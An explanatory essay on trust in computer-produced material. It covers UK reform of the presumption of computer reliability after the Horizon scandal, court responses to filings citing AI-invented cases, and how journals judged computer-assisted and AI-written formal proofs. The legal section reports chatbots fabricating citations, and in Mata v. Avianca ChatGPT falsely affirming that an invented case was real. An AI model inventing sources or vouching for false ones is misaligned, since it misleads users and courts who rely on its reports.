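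Defenders of the presumption, who for years included ministers, blame the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. The Court of Appeal's 2021 judgment supports them. The court found that the Post Office had treated shortfalls recorded by an unreliable system as certain losses and left defendants to prove otherwise. In a passage quoted by infolaw, the judges called this an "improper burden", which suggests that they blamed the Post Office rather than the law. Infolaw itself calls the disclosure explanation only "partly true".

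The two explanations fit together. A prosecutor who does not have to prove that a system works has less reason to look for its faults, and a defendant who cannot see its records cannot make the prosecutor look. The presumption therefore made the Post Office's failures much more damaging, even if it did not cause them.

Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters. Under *Shephard*, the Post Office could have called a manager who used Horizon every day and had noticed nothing wrong. Fujitsu could also have supplied the formal assurance. Long after the repeal, its staff still signed witness statements that closely followed section 69, declaring that to the best of their knowledge the system had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the information. In the High Court in 2019, one of them accepted that the wording was standard.

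In Misra's case the prosecution called an engineer with deep technical knowledge, whose evidence would very probably have satisfied section 69. A barrister advising the Post Office concluded in 2013 that the engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The engineer later said that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

An older Post Office scandal partly tests whether section 69 protected defendants. Before Horizon, some branches did their accounts with a program called Capture. Lord Beamish, who exposed its faults, counts 29 people whom the Post Office prosecuted, largely in the 1990s, when section 69 was in force. One of them, Patricia Owen, was found guilty in 1998 and has since died. Her case is now before the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office is opposing it. No Capture conviction had been overturned by February 2026. In June, Flinders (2026)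 reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group saw a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. If the group is right, section 69 failed to prevent a smaller version of the Horizon injustice. But it is unclear how far these prosecutions relied on computer documents, or whether anyone raised section 69 at trial.

Section 69 might still have helped some defendants. It gave the defence a reason to question a witness about the computer without first finding a fault, and a Fujitsu employee might have hesitated to sign a certificate knowing that signing a false one was a crime. Lawyers might also have advised fewer clients to plead guilty. But the section as courts applied it would probably have prevented only a minority of the convictions. A rule that made the Post Office hand over Fujitsu's error log would have had a much better chance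 of preventing convictions.

### What the experts proposed in 2020

A group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a similar rule to the Ministry of Justice in November 2020, at a minister's invitation. The group included Paul Marshall, a barrister who later represented some of the sub-postmasters, and Stephen Mason, an authority on electronic evidence. Under their plan, anyone relying on computer evidence would first disclose basic records, such as the list of known bugs, security audits and the history of changes to the system. If the records revealed serious problems, or did not exist, that party would have to prove that no such problems had affected the evidence.

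Unlike section 69, this plan deals with the defendant's lack of access. It also does not require an expert inquiry in every case, because a well-run organisation should already keep these records. It would work less well for a small business using someone else's software. A prosecutor willing to hide a bug might also hide the list, though a missing list would be easy to notice.

### A long consultation

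The ministry did not adopt the plan. In April 2024 Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on technology, proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption, and a Labour peer added her name to it. When peers tried again in December, Labour was in power and the Labour peer who had backed Kidron's amendment was the minister responsible for the bill. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, pointed this out in the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

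The UK government finally asked for evidence in January 2025. Launching the call for evidence, the justice minister Sarah Sackman criticised "a blanket 'no questions asked' acceptance" of digital evidence, Computer Weekly reported. The government proposed distinguishing evidence that software generates from evidence it merely records. The reform would cover reports compiled automatically from what hospital staff enter on handheld devices, but not reports of data extracted from mobile phones. That boundary is doubtful, because extraction software has to find and decode the data and can make mistakes doing so. The government also asked whether there were enough qualified experts to test software and how other countries certify it.

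The call for evidence closed in April 2025. Ministers were still evaluating the responses in February 2026, when Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would restore section 69. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister in the Lords, accepted that the presumption could be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants. But she warned in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that the amendment could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because the old wording would now also cover routine material such as medical records and printouts from the police computer. She saw a better case for a rule limited to prosecutions that depend solely or mainly on computer evidence.

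Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and replaced it in March with one that abolished the presumption but did not require proof in every case. A court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answered Levitt's objection, since most defendants would have no reason to dispute routine material. It was also fairer than the existing rule because a defendant could challenge the evidence without first proving a fault. Its weakness was that a judge might decide that nobody could reasonably challenge a widely used system, and many people once thought that about Horizon.

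Levitt preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases and can be changed without a new Act. Arbuthnot gave her the benefit of the doubt but said that her plan left in place the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, he also read out examples she had sent him of stricter rules abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires some systems to pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output. Arbuthnot noted that criminal courts in such countries had not ground to a halt. That weakens the argument that any stricter rule would be unworkable, though *Shephard* shows that courts may require very little proof even under a strict rule.

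According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron asked how a defendant without proper access to the system would contest a computer error under the new process. The answer depends on the details of the rules. Chakrabarti withdrew her second amendment because of Levitt's plan. The bill had become the Victims and Courts Act by early May (UK Parliament, 2026). The plan to change the court rules is the latest known step towards reform, almost seven years after the High Court's findings on Horizon.

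## How have courts dealt with filings that cite invented cases?

The rules on hearsay and authentication govern evidence, not briefs, the written arguments in which lawyers tell a judge what the law is and cite earlier decisions in support. Judges could once assume that those decisions at least existed. By November 2026, a public database listed more than 2,300 court decisions about filings that relied on material invented by AI, mostly citations to nonexistent cases.

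### How a chatbot invents a case

A language model writes by predicting which text is likely to come next. American legal citations follow a rigid pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. A model trained on many citations can fill in this pattern with plausible names and numbers whether or not the case exists. It usually gets famous cases right because their details recur in its training text. It may have seen few cases on an obscure point, and unless the program looks cases up in a database, nothing checks the citations it produces. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that standard tests make the problem worse because they score a lucky guess higher than an answer of "I don't know".

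The best-known invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and a citation to a real volume, but the citation belonged to a different case. It named a panel of three real judges, one of whom sat on a different appeals court from the one that supposedly decided it. The decision also quoted other invented cases.

### From a knee injury to a $5,000 penalty

ChatGPT produced *Varghese* for Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in New York. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the treaty on international air travel, and Schwartz hoped to show that a bankruptcy had paused that deadline. Judge Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that Schwartz had always practised in state courts and that his firm's research service gave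 him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a "super search engine".

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue his side, then asked it for supporting cases, and then for more. He could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had not read any of the decisions it cited.

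Schwartz and LoDuca filed the brief, which cited cases invented by ChatGPT, on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Judge Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz later admitted that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes. He did not tell the court that he had used ChatGPT until 25 May, after Castel had threatened sanctions.

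On 22 June Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's objection. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. The same day he dismissed Mata's claim because it had been filed too late.

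Other courts had acted on similar filings before Castel ruled in *Mata*. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists a Brazilian electoral court that fined a lawyer in April 2023 over a filing partly written with ChatGPT. A court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint over invented cases eight days before Castel's ruling.

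### A new certificate or an old duty?

Some judges acted before Castel decided on a penalty. On 30 May 2023, days after newspapers picked up the story, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued a standing order, which applied to every case before him. It required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. A week later, Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified their citations. These binding orders came within three months of Avianca's objection, an unusually fast response.

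In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate like Starr's for lawyers and people representing themselves. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recalls in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the court received thirteen comments, many of which called the rule unnecessary. In June 2024, the court dropped the proposal and instead reminded lawyers to check their filings.

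The commenters relied mainly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing under that rule certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. An invented case cannot support a claim, whether a person or a program made it up. Castel had already applied the rule as written to cases invented by ChatGPT. Relying on Rule 11 also avoids the need to define AI, whereas an order as broad as Baylson's could cover an ordinary legal search engine.

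The American Bar Association, the country's main professional body for lawyers, took the same approach in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion applies existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts, to generative AI. It tells law firm managers to set clear policies and says how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory and does not bind any court.

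The facts of *Mata* support the argument from existing duties. LoDuca had already sworn to the truth of a document he had barely read, and a second certificate would probably have made little difference to him. The argument is weaker for people without lawyers, who may never have heard of Rule 11. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out that courts' guides for such people do not mention AI or the risk of sanctions. A certificate on the filing form would at least warn them.

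Some courts have since issued specific instructions. The federal trial court for southern Texas, in the Fifth Circuit, has a standing order against using AI without checking its output, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes a change to Florida's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Elrod still considers the old rules sufficient, although her opinion lists eleven cases since late 2024 in which lawyers filed invented material in the Fifth Circuit's lower courts. Nobody has compared courts that require a certificate with courts that don't, so it is unclear whether the abandoned rule would have prevented any of the eleven.

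### The English High Court's warning

In June 2025 England's High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI. In the other, a claim for tens of millions of pounds against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI.

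Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, listed what a court can do about such filings. It can admonish the lawyer publicly, make the lawyer pay costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a professional regulator, begin contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, call in the police. Deliberately putting false material before a court can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt but decided against proceedings, partly because she was so junior.

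Sharp also wrote that guidance alone had not been enough and called on heads of barristers' chambers and managers of law firms to take practical steps. Fake citations continued to appear. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 confirmed and suspected British cases in October 2026.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin started his database in April 2025, when he was teaching law students about language models and found little data on the subject. Willison's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reports that it held 116 cases the following month, and eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports 690 by mid-December. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave the latest total, 2,334, on 23 November 2026.

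Most of the people involved had no lawyer. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) analysed the database in October, when it contained 1,492 American entries. Self-represented people accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

An entry normally means that a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. Charlotin leaves out unconfirmed allegations, apart from a few he judged worth including. Many entries record only a warning. Fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored are missing, as are rulings Charlotin hasn't found. American cases are probably overrepresented because American court records are easier to search.

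The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". American federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, so the recorded filings with invented citations are a tiny share of litigation, though each one can take up hours of a judge's time.

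### Larger fines, but not typical ones

The largest penalties have become much larger since *Mata*. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, court orders in December 2025 and March 2026 totaled $110,204, the highest American figure involving a lawyer that Vaquill found. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the responsible lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the fakes, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each and imposed a six-month suspension from practice before it.

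The typical penalty is still small. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000, less than Castel imposed in 2023. These amounts mix fines with opponents' legal fees, so they are only a rough guide. Some early penalties were heavier. In November 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days, after he blamed an intern for ChatGPT's mistakes.

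A lawyer's dishonesty about fabricated material often affects the penalty more than the material does. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more candid. This approach gives lawyers a stronger reason to confess once caught than to check their filings beforehand.

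Judges have also been gentler with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York state cases in a year, six of them involving self-represented people, and no big fines for the non-lawyers. That seems fair, since people without lawyers often cannot use the commercial databases where lawyers check citations. But it also means that self-represented people, the largest group in Charlotin's database, have the least reason to fear a penalty.

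### When judges made the same mistake

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors from AI. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of a drug company. His opinion misquoted real cases and misstated their outcomes. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. His order named parties who were not in the lawsuit and attributed words to the law that it did not contain. Lawyers had pointed out the errors in both rulings.

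In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern in his office had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a clerk in his had used Perplexity, an AI search service. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Their offices had full access to legal databases, so a lack of access cannot explain the errors. As in *Mata*, someone had signed another person's work without checking it.

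On 31 July 2025 the administrative office of the federal courts circulated interim guidance on AI. The guidance allows judges and their staff to use AI but warns them not to delegate decisions to it. It also tells them to verify AI output and encourages each court to set its own policy. Judge Neals adopted a written policy for his office. Judge Wingate began requiring a second person to review each draft and printed copies of the cited cases to be attached. Judges in England had received similar guidance in December 2023, before any known error of this kind by an English judge.

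### Why did the cases keep coming?

Willison had hoped that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. The figures for the next three years suggest that it did not, and some judges have drawn the same conclusion. In February 2025, a federal court in Indiana, quoted by Liu and colleagues, said that lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct."

But more people were also using AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The exact share is uncertain. One detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same 2026 complaints depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated their estimate against filings known to contain invented material. Santa Clara is also in Silicon Valley,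 where people may have started using AI unusually early. Still, growth near this scale could produce many more fake citations even as the typical user became more careful.

Better detection probably contributed as well. Judges and opposing lawyers learned from *Mata* what to look for, and people could report what they found to Charlotin's database. eDiscovery Today doubts this explanation, because better detection should also have turned up many older cases. It later did turn up some. Robert's figures imply that about 940 of the cases now in the database date from before 2026, yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. New rulings in the last two weeks of that year probably don't account for the whole difference.

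Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November. This looks like the first sustained fall, but Charlotin will probably find more rulings from the recent quarters.

If the fall is real, sanctions may not be the main cause. Charlotin largely attributes it to better AI models and tools, though he also develops a citation checker and so has an interest in technical solutions. The evidence on models is mixed. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented or misrepresented 6.57 per cent of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. Stronger models have come out since, but many people without lawyers use free ones.

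Wider use is probably the main reason for the growth up to 2025, with better detection adding to it. Well-publicised penalties did not stop lawyers from filing fakes, but without an error rate nobody can say how many more there would have been without the penalties. Penalties were never likely to deter people who go to court once in their lives and have not heard of *Mata*.

Automatic checks could reach those people. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from briefs and tested whether GPT-5, with access to legal databases, could find them. It caught every non-existent case and 84 per cent of the real cases that the excerpts misrepresented. It found only 18 per cent of wrong page references, largely because free databases often omit the official page numbers. A court could run such a check when a document arrives, before a judge or an opponent spends time on it. But Elrod observes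 that AI errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which a search for the case name will not catch.

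## How did mathematics journals judge proofs that people could not check by hand?

The specialists who referee a mathematics paper normally have to follow the whole argument. In June 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois announced a proof that nobody could follow in full, because a program had carried out steps too numerous for people to check by hand. It was the first computer-assisted proof of a famous theorem.

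### How Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later, so mathematicians already knew that checking by hand could fail.

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's strategy, which was to assume that some maps need five colours and consider one with as few regions as possible. If that map contained a region with three neighbours, shrinking the region away would leave a smaller map that could be coloured with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for the missing region, so the original map would not need five. Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions reducible if an argument of this kind shows that a smallest counterexample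 cannot contain it.

Every map has a region with five neighbours or fewer. Kempe's argument was correct for regions with up to four neighbours but wrong for those with five. Appel and Haken replaced the five-neighbour case with a list of more than 1,800 larger arrangements, called configurations. They had to prove that a smallest counterexample must contain at least one configuration on the list, and that every configuration was reducible, meaning that it could not appear in a smallest counterexample. Together these results mean that no counterexample exists.

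Appel and Haken proved the first result largely by hand. They assigned each region a charge of six minus the number of its neighbours, so that by Euler's formula the total charge was exactly 12. They then used hundreds of rules to move charge between nearby regions without changing the total, so some region had to end up with a positive charge. They went through the ways this could happen and showed that one of their configurations always appeared.

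The computer checked reducibility. For each configuration, a program tested whether each colouring of the ring of regions around it extended inwards, if necessary after swapping some colours. A ring of fourteen regions, the largest size they used, has 199,291 essentially different colourings. The whole job took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, the university's own journal, published the proof in September 1977, about fifteen months after the announcement. The journal made no special rule for the paper and sent it to specialists in the problem. The referee for the reducibility half compared the results with those of his own program. More than 400 pages of supporting diagrams came on microfiche, sheets of film that must be read with a magnifying viewer.

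The hand-checked part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem caused more trouble than the computer-checked part. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen who had worked through about 40 per cent of the hand checking, found an error that Appel and Haken had to repair. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof, gave up, and wrote a simpler one with 633 configurations. They said that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified all of the original's hand-checked part. Readers could have checked the microfiche, but most didn't because it was so tedious.

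### Tymoczko's objection

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1979 that the four-color theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, he thought, they had accepted a proof because someone could survey it, meaning read and grasp all of it. Nobody could survey the computer's reducibility calculations. Mathematicians believed them because they had evidence that the machine and its program worked, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested partly on an experiment. He compared its supporters to Martian mathematicians who accept a result because their most brilliant colleague, Simon, says it is true.

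Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. He argued that the computer gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs but did not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that the experimental element in proofs predated computers, because anyone who relies on a long hand calculation trusts that the person who did it made no mistakes, which is also a belief about the world.

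The replies to Tymoczko seem right that Appel and Haken had proved the four-color theorem. But Tymoczko had identified a real problem for editors. Referees could no longer judge such a proof by reading it, and journals had not agreed on what other evidence to accept. The *Illinois Journal* had found a referee with a suitable program partly by luck, because several groups happened to be working on the same problem with similar methods.

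### The Kepler conjecture and the 99 per cent verdict

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, had more difficulty with a proof by Thomas Hales. In 1998 Hales announced that he had proved a conjecture Johannes Kepler made in 1611. Kepler thought that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space.

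Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson reduced the problem to several thousand ways in which balls might cluster around a central ball. They needed an upper limit on how densely each cluster could pack. The exact geometry was too hard to optimise, so they replaced it with looser conditions, written as linear inequalities, which computers handle well. If a cluster could not beat Kepler's pyramid even under the looser conditions, it could not do so in reality. This required solving around 100,000 optimisation problems. The submission consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

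The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, led by the Hungarian mathematician Gábor Fejes Tóth, to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They ran a seminar on the proof and studied it for about four years. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Everything they had tested had held up, but they could not certify the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, the editor, told Hales that the referees never would, because they had run out of energy.

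The referees' figure of 99 per cent expressed their confidence rather than a calculation, and journals have no category for a theorem that is almost certainly proved. The editors first planned to print a warning that the referees could not verify everything, but they dropped it and in 2005 published only the human part of the argument, which was about 120 pages long. *Discrete & Computational Geometry*, a more specialised journal, devoted an issue to the full version in 2006, eight years after Hales announced the proof.

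The *Annals* also adopted a policy of considering computer-assisted proofs for exceptionally important theorems. Referees would check the human part of a proof, which reduces the problem to a computation, in the traditional way. They might not check the computer part line by line, but would examine how the authors had guarded against errors, for example by controlling rounding and running consistency checks. The authors had to supply their code and output for the journal's website.

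This policy resembles how American courts treat computer records, where a party describes the process that produced a record instead of proving every entry. The policy is sensible, and it openly states what referees might leave unchecked. Publishing the code also lets later readers look for mistakes. Under the policy, editors could publish a proof like Hales's without certifying it, but Hales wanted certainty that his proof was correct.

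### Hales's own answer

In 2003 Hales started a project to produce a formal proof, one written so that a small trusted program can check every logical step. More than twenty people joined him. They finished in August 2014, and the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published their account in 2017. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the project took about twenty years of human work and 500,000 lines of proof. The team found errors in the original text, but none that invalidated the proof. Georges Gonthier had already completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

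Formal proof largely answers Tymoczko's objection. People still rely on a computer, but the program they must trust is small and general, so its users also test it whenever they check other proofs. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust programs written for a single theorem.

Formal verification also changes what a referee does. The program can check the steps, but people must check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It uses Lean, the most popular system for formal proofs among mathematicians. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way of typing this into Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

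An expert would spot that mistake in seconds, but other statements are much harder to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

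The checking program can also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof", produced with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step of a proof. A week-old version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that his team had a fix ready an hour after someone traced the fault.

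By October Lean came with four additional checkers. De Moura describes one of them, con-leche, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote con-leche under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent if ordinary set theory is. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular. But a false proof would now have to pass several programs written in different languages, a far stricter test than any journal has applied to a paper.

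### The Riemann hypothesis without a paper

Until recently, the main objection to formal proof was the labour it required. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Four days later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a new result, with both a written and a formal proof, that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the formal proof took only another 17 hours.

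On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

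No panel of referees could have read that. The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, as they describe in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They followed four tests that Buzzard had published eight days before:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement, because it was part of Mathlib before the proof existed.
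- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the university's servers and also found no errors. Hales's referees had spent four years on a much shorter proof and could not certify it.

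Outsiders sometimes lack the computing power to check a proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. It is awkward for a referee to depend on the author for equipment, though there is no sign that the loan affected the result in this case.

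The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct, and that nobody understands it or can take responsibility for it. The first objection is weak because it applies to almost any long proof, and this one has passed much stricter tests than most. The second is stronger. Appel and Haken completely understood their own argument and used the machine only to check cases, whereas people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but are still working out why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft explanation, written with AI help, that still assumes thirteen of the steps it needs without proving them.

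### How the mathematical institutions responded

The International Mathematical Union, the worldwide federation of national mathematical bodies, endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues published in June 2026. They hold that human authors remain solely responsible for the correctness of published results and for citing earlier work. They want mathematical results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed outlets, which press releases and blog posts cannot replace. For results that come from automated tools, they suggest that journals might require a human description of the central argument, and formal verification "when appropriate".

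The declaration was a quick response, but it binds nobody, and the companies did not wait for peer review. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on its own website, and Alpöge released code. The declaration's advice is also hard to apply to the Riemann proof, because nobody could yet supply the human description. More than 600 mathematicians answered a survey about how AI companies should release results. The resulting recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), restate the norm that authors should understand an argument and check it themselves.

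Credit has caused more argument than correctness. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) praised OpenAI's proof but noted that it closely followed a strategy of Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. He said OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen that work before its release, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

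Refereeing might not settle such a dispute, because a referee can compare a paper with the published literature but has no access to a company's training data. The European society also complained that other mathematicians could not use the model, which was internal to OpenAI.

### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers a $1 million prize each for solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its directors approved in 2018, requires a solution to answer the problem as officially stated and to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. The Institute judges acceptance from evidence such as later papers, conferences and awards. If it decides to consider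 the solution further, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, before deciding on the prize.

The two-year wait begins with publication in the journal, not with the announcement. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's paper on the day of its release, the Institute could not have considered it under these rules before September 2028. For the Riemann hypothesis, the wait cannot begin until someone produces something a journal can publish. The Institute may relax its requirements for the journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. The rules make no such exception for the two-year wait, though the Institute can amend them.

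Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians published detailed accounts of it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its prize in 2010, but he declined it. Similarly, other people may write the version of the Riemann proof that referees read.

OpenAI has said that it will not claim the prize. That may make little difference, because the Institute does not take submissions and decides whom to consider. It can also include someone in an award if the solution depends crucially on insights that person had already published. This could help Córdoba and his colleagues, but it is less clear that it would help anyone whose work was unpublished when OpenAI began.

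The Clay Mathematics Institute has so far kept its rules. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 2026), it called its process "deliberately unhurried". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), it acknowledged that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote the rules. It maintained that the rules' underlying principles were still valid: correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

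A two-year wait now adds little assurance that a proof is correct when experts have agreed on the formal statement and several programs have checked the proof. The wait still gives people time to work out who contributed what, and the Navier–Stokes dispute suggests that they need it. It is less clear what the Institute will do if mathematicians accept a proof before anyone understands it. Torres reports that Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* expected this to happen with the Riemann proof. The 2018 rules require only general acceptance, but the Institute's December statement suggests that it also wants mathematicians to understand the proof.

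### Did the journals adapt?

Journals adapted a little. The *Illinois Journal* used a referee with an independent program, and the *Annals* required authors to publish their code. Neither journal could certify everything it published, and in both cases people outside the editorial process finally removed the doubt. The strongest point in the journals' favour is that the *Annals* referees refused to claim more than they knew. If they had approved the paper without reservation, Hales would have had less reason to spend eleven years on a formal proof.

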